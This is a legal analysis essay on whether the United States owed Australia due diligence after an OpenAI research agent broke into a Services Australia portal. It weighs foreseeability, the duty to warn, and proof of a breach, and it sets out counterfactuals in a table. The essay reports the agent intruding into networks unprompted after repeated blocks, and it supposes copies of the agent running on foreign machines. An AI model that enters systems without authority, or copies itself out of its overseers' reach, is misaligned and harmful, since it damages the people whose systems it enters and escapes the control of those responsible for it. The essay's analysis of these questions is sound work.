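Australia's own leaders have weakened both arguments. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and Albanese later described the direct implications as minor. A tribunal would treat these remarks as admissions, so an American lawyer would quote them early. Ministers had good reason to reassure the public, but a government that may bring a claim should describe the harm precisely and avoid words such as "minor" until its investigators have finished.

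### What the United States knew

By June, an informed government could have foreseen the general risk that an agent might break into a real network without instructions. The United States should therefore have foreseen it, and this step is narrowly met. Six days before the intrusion, the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, so it already regarded some models as dangerous.

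The United States would reply that this order concerned people who might misuse a model, whereas nobody misused OpenAI's agent. The clearest public cases of agents breaking into outside companies unprompted also came later, in July, so Australia would have to rely on laboratory tests, expert reports and warnings about future systems.

*Corfu Channel* also requires knowledge of this particular intrusion, and whether the United States had it is unknown. Any FBI contact over the Hugging Face intrusion could not show knowledge in June, because that intrusion happened in July. But an official who learned through such contact that OpenAI's agents had attacked one outsider would have had an obvious reason to ask whether they had attacked others, which OpenAI knew by 12 August.

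Two facts could settle the point. One is whether CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the internal model. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the centre access to major new models, but that agreement may not cover an internal research model. The other is when OpenAI told American agencies about intrusions into their own sites. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that agents had infiltrated sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If those agencies knew in August, the United States would find it hard to explain why nobody asked whether foreign governments were affected too.

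### Whether the United States took too little care

On 18 June, little binding law covered how OpenAI isolated or monitored internal agents, and no federal law specifically required it to report an intrusion. California's law was in force, but an intrusion like this falls far below its threshold of deaths or damage. New York's law and the White House accord were still to come. Ordinary computer crime law punishes people who deliberately enter a system without authority, so it does not fit a case where nobody told the agent to break in.

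Whether these gaps amounted to a lack of due diligence in June is still unknown. The United States could argue that few governments then had a rule that would have stopped the agent. Australia had none, and an expert at the University of Sydney told The Straits Times in September that the country had no federal oversight of AI models. The *Alabama* arbitrators, however, rejected this kind of defence. Capability also raises the standard of care, and the United States hosted the company and had just shown that it could shut down a laboratory's service within hours.

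The American position was weaker by September. A government would probably fall short of the standard if it knew of the July intrusions and still had no way to learn from its laboratories which foreign systems their agents had entered. But that failure came after the Medicare intrusion and so could not have caused it.

### Whether the United States owed Australia a warning

Whether the United States breached its duty to warn is unknown, because that depends on when American officials knew, or should have known, of the intrusion. OpenAI's email would not have fulfilled that duty, since a company's notice cannot replace a government's.

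Australia would argue that a diligent government would have asked OpenAI about other victims in July and passed on the answer in August, about four weeks before the company's email. The agent had gone by then, but the weakness it had used was still open to anyone else who found it. The United States would say that the weakness was in Australia's own website, and that it had no duty to warn a foreign government about a flaw it had never heard of. It could add that there is no evidence that any officials received notice before Australia's did.

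### What Australia could prove and claim

The evidence of the intrusion is very good. OpenAI has admitted it, Services Australia has the server records, and Australian investigators have examined them. Causation would be easier to show than in most cases because the agent was blocked repeatedly before it broke in. A monitor that stopped a run after several blocked attempts would probably have prevented the intrusion, whatever route the agent chose.

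But almost none of this evidence concerns the American government. Australia cannot yet prove a breach, so this step is not met. Australia would also have to decide how much of its secret review to show a tribunal.

If Australia proved a breach, it could ask the United States to admit it, adopt binding rules on internal agents and cover Australia's extra costs, such as outside technicians. No court could hear the case without American consent.

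Australia's best claim would allege that the United States failed to make OpenAI look for other victims after July, or failed to pass on what it learned. The claim would leave out the stolen data. A tribunal could find such a breach even without significant harm if Australia showed that the United States had a specific duty to take that step and did not take it. Australia could expect a declaration at most.

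Australia has shown little sign of wanting to make a claim against the United States. Albanese described a protest to Altman, who cannot answer for the United States, and the government has put its effort into domestic law and joint statements with other countries. That is sensible politics, but customary law develops partly from the claims states make against each other. If Australia treats the intrusion as a company's misconduct and never raises the American duty of due diligence, other governments will find it harder to cite the case as evidence that the duty exists.

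### Australia's own precautions

Australia had been warned about its defences. Its Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* told government bodies to expect a "vulnerability storm" as advanced AI made old weaknesses more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026) summarises the advice as fixing long-neglected basics. An earlier audit by the ANAO, the national auditor, had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial, and the agency had accepted ten recommendations to improve them.

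Australian agencies did not detect the intrusion in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email. Marles compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that, after the announcement, the government ordered departments to urgently review outdated systems. In October, the government had to take down and repair several websites after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

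Services Australia was also slow to notice the warning. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times that long.

None of this would excuse an American breach, since a state's duty to supervise its laboratories does not depend on how well other states secure their systems, but it could reduce what Australia recovered. The nine days probably added no damage, since the agent had left in June, but an affected state cannot count on that. The remedy is cheap. It requires a mailbox that someone monitors at all hours and a rule that any report of an AI system inside a government network goes to the national cyber agency the same day.

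### Changing one fact at a time

Each column after the second changes a single fact and leaves the rest of the incident as it was.

| Step | As it happened | Patient records taken | Copies left running | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is a state of origin | Met | Met | Met, and states hosting copies owe duties too | Met |
| A rule covers the harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, unless the copies do physical damage | Unknown |
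| The harm is significant | Not met | Met | Probably met | No longer needed |
| The risk was foreseeable in June | Met, narrowly | Met, narrowly | Unknown | No longer needed |
| The United States took too little care | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No longer needed |
| The United States owed a warning | Unknown | Unknown | Met once it knew or should have known of the copies | Probably met from August |
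| Australia can prove a breach | Not met | Not met | Unknown, but easier for any delay after notice | Unknown, and depends on sovereignty |
| A court could hear the case without American consent | No | No | No | No |

If thousands of people's medical histories were taken, the harm would clearly be significant. It would still not be physical, so Australia would still have to rely on *Corfu Channel* and on a reading of sovereignty that the United States disputes. The patients would have a stronger complaint than the government, under the right to privacy, but the United States denies owing such duties to people abroad. A warning would also be more useful, because patients could watch for fraud or blackmail.

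If the agent had copied itself onto Services Australia's machines and others abroad, the harm would continue for as long as the copies ran, and so would any breach. The United States would have to make OpenAI help find the copies, and a refusal or delay would be much easier to prove than poor supervision in June. But the United States could argue that informed observers in June did not yet expect an agent to replicate itself under real conditions.

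Australia's delay would also become harmful. Copies working at the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have taken more than 30,000 actions in the nine days before the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the email. Australia would itself owe a duty to other countries if the copies used its machines to attack them.

If an American government laboratory had run the agent, the intrusion could count as an act of the United States. Australia would then have to show that entering the portal and writing files to its server violated Australian sovereignty, a point on which states disagree. It would not have to show poor supervision, foreseeability or significant harm. What the laboratory's officials knew would count as the state's knowledge, so if the laboratory recorded the intrusion on 12 August and stayed silent until 10 September, the United States would be close to Albania's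 position. The United States might still dispute attribution, since private contractors run most of its national laboratories. Australia would then have to meet the tests for attributing a contractor's conduct to the state.
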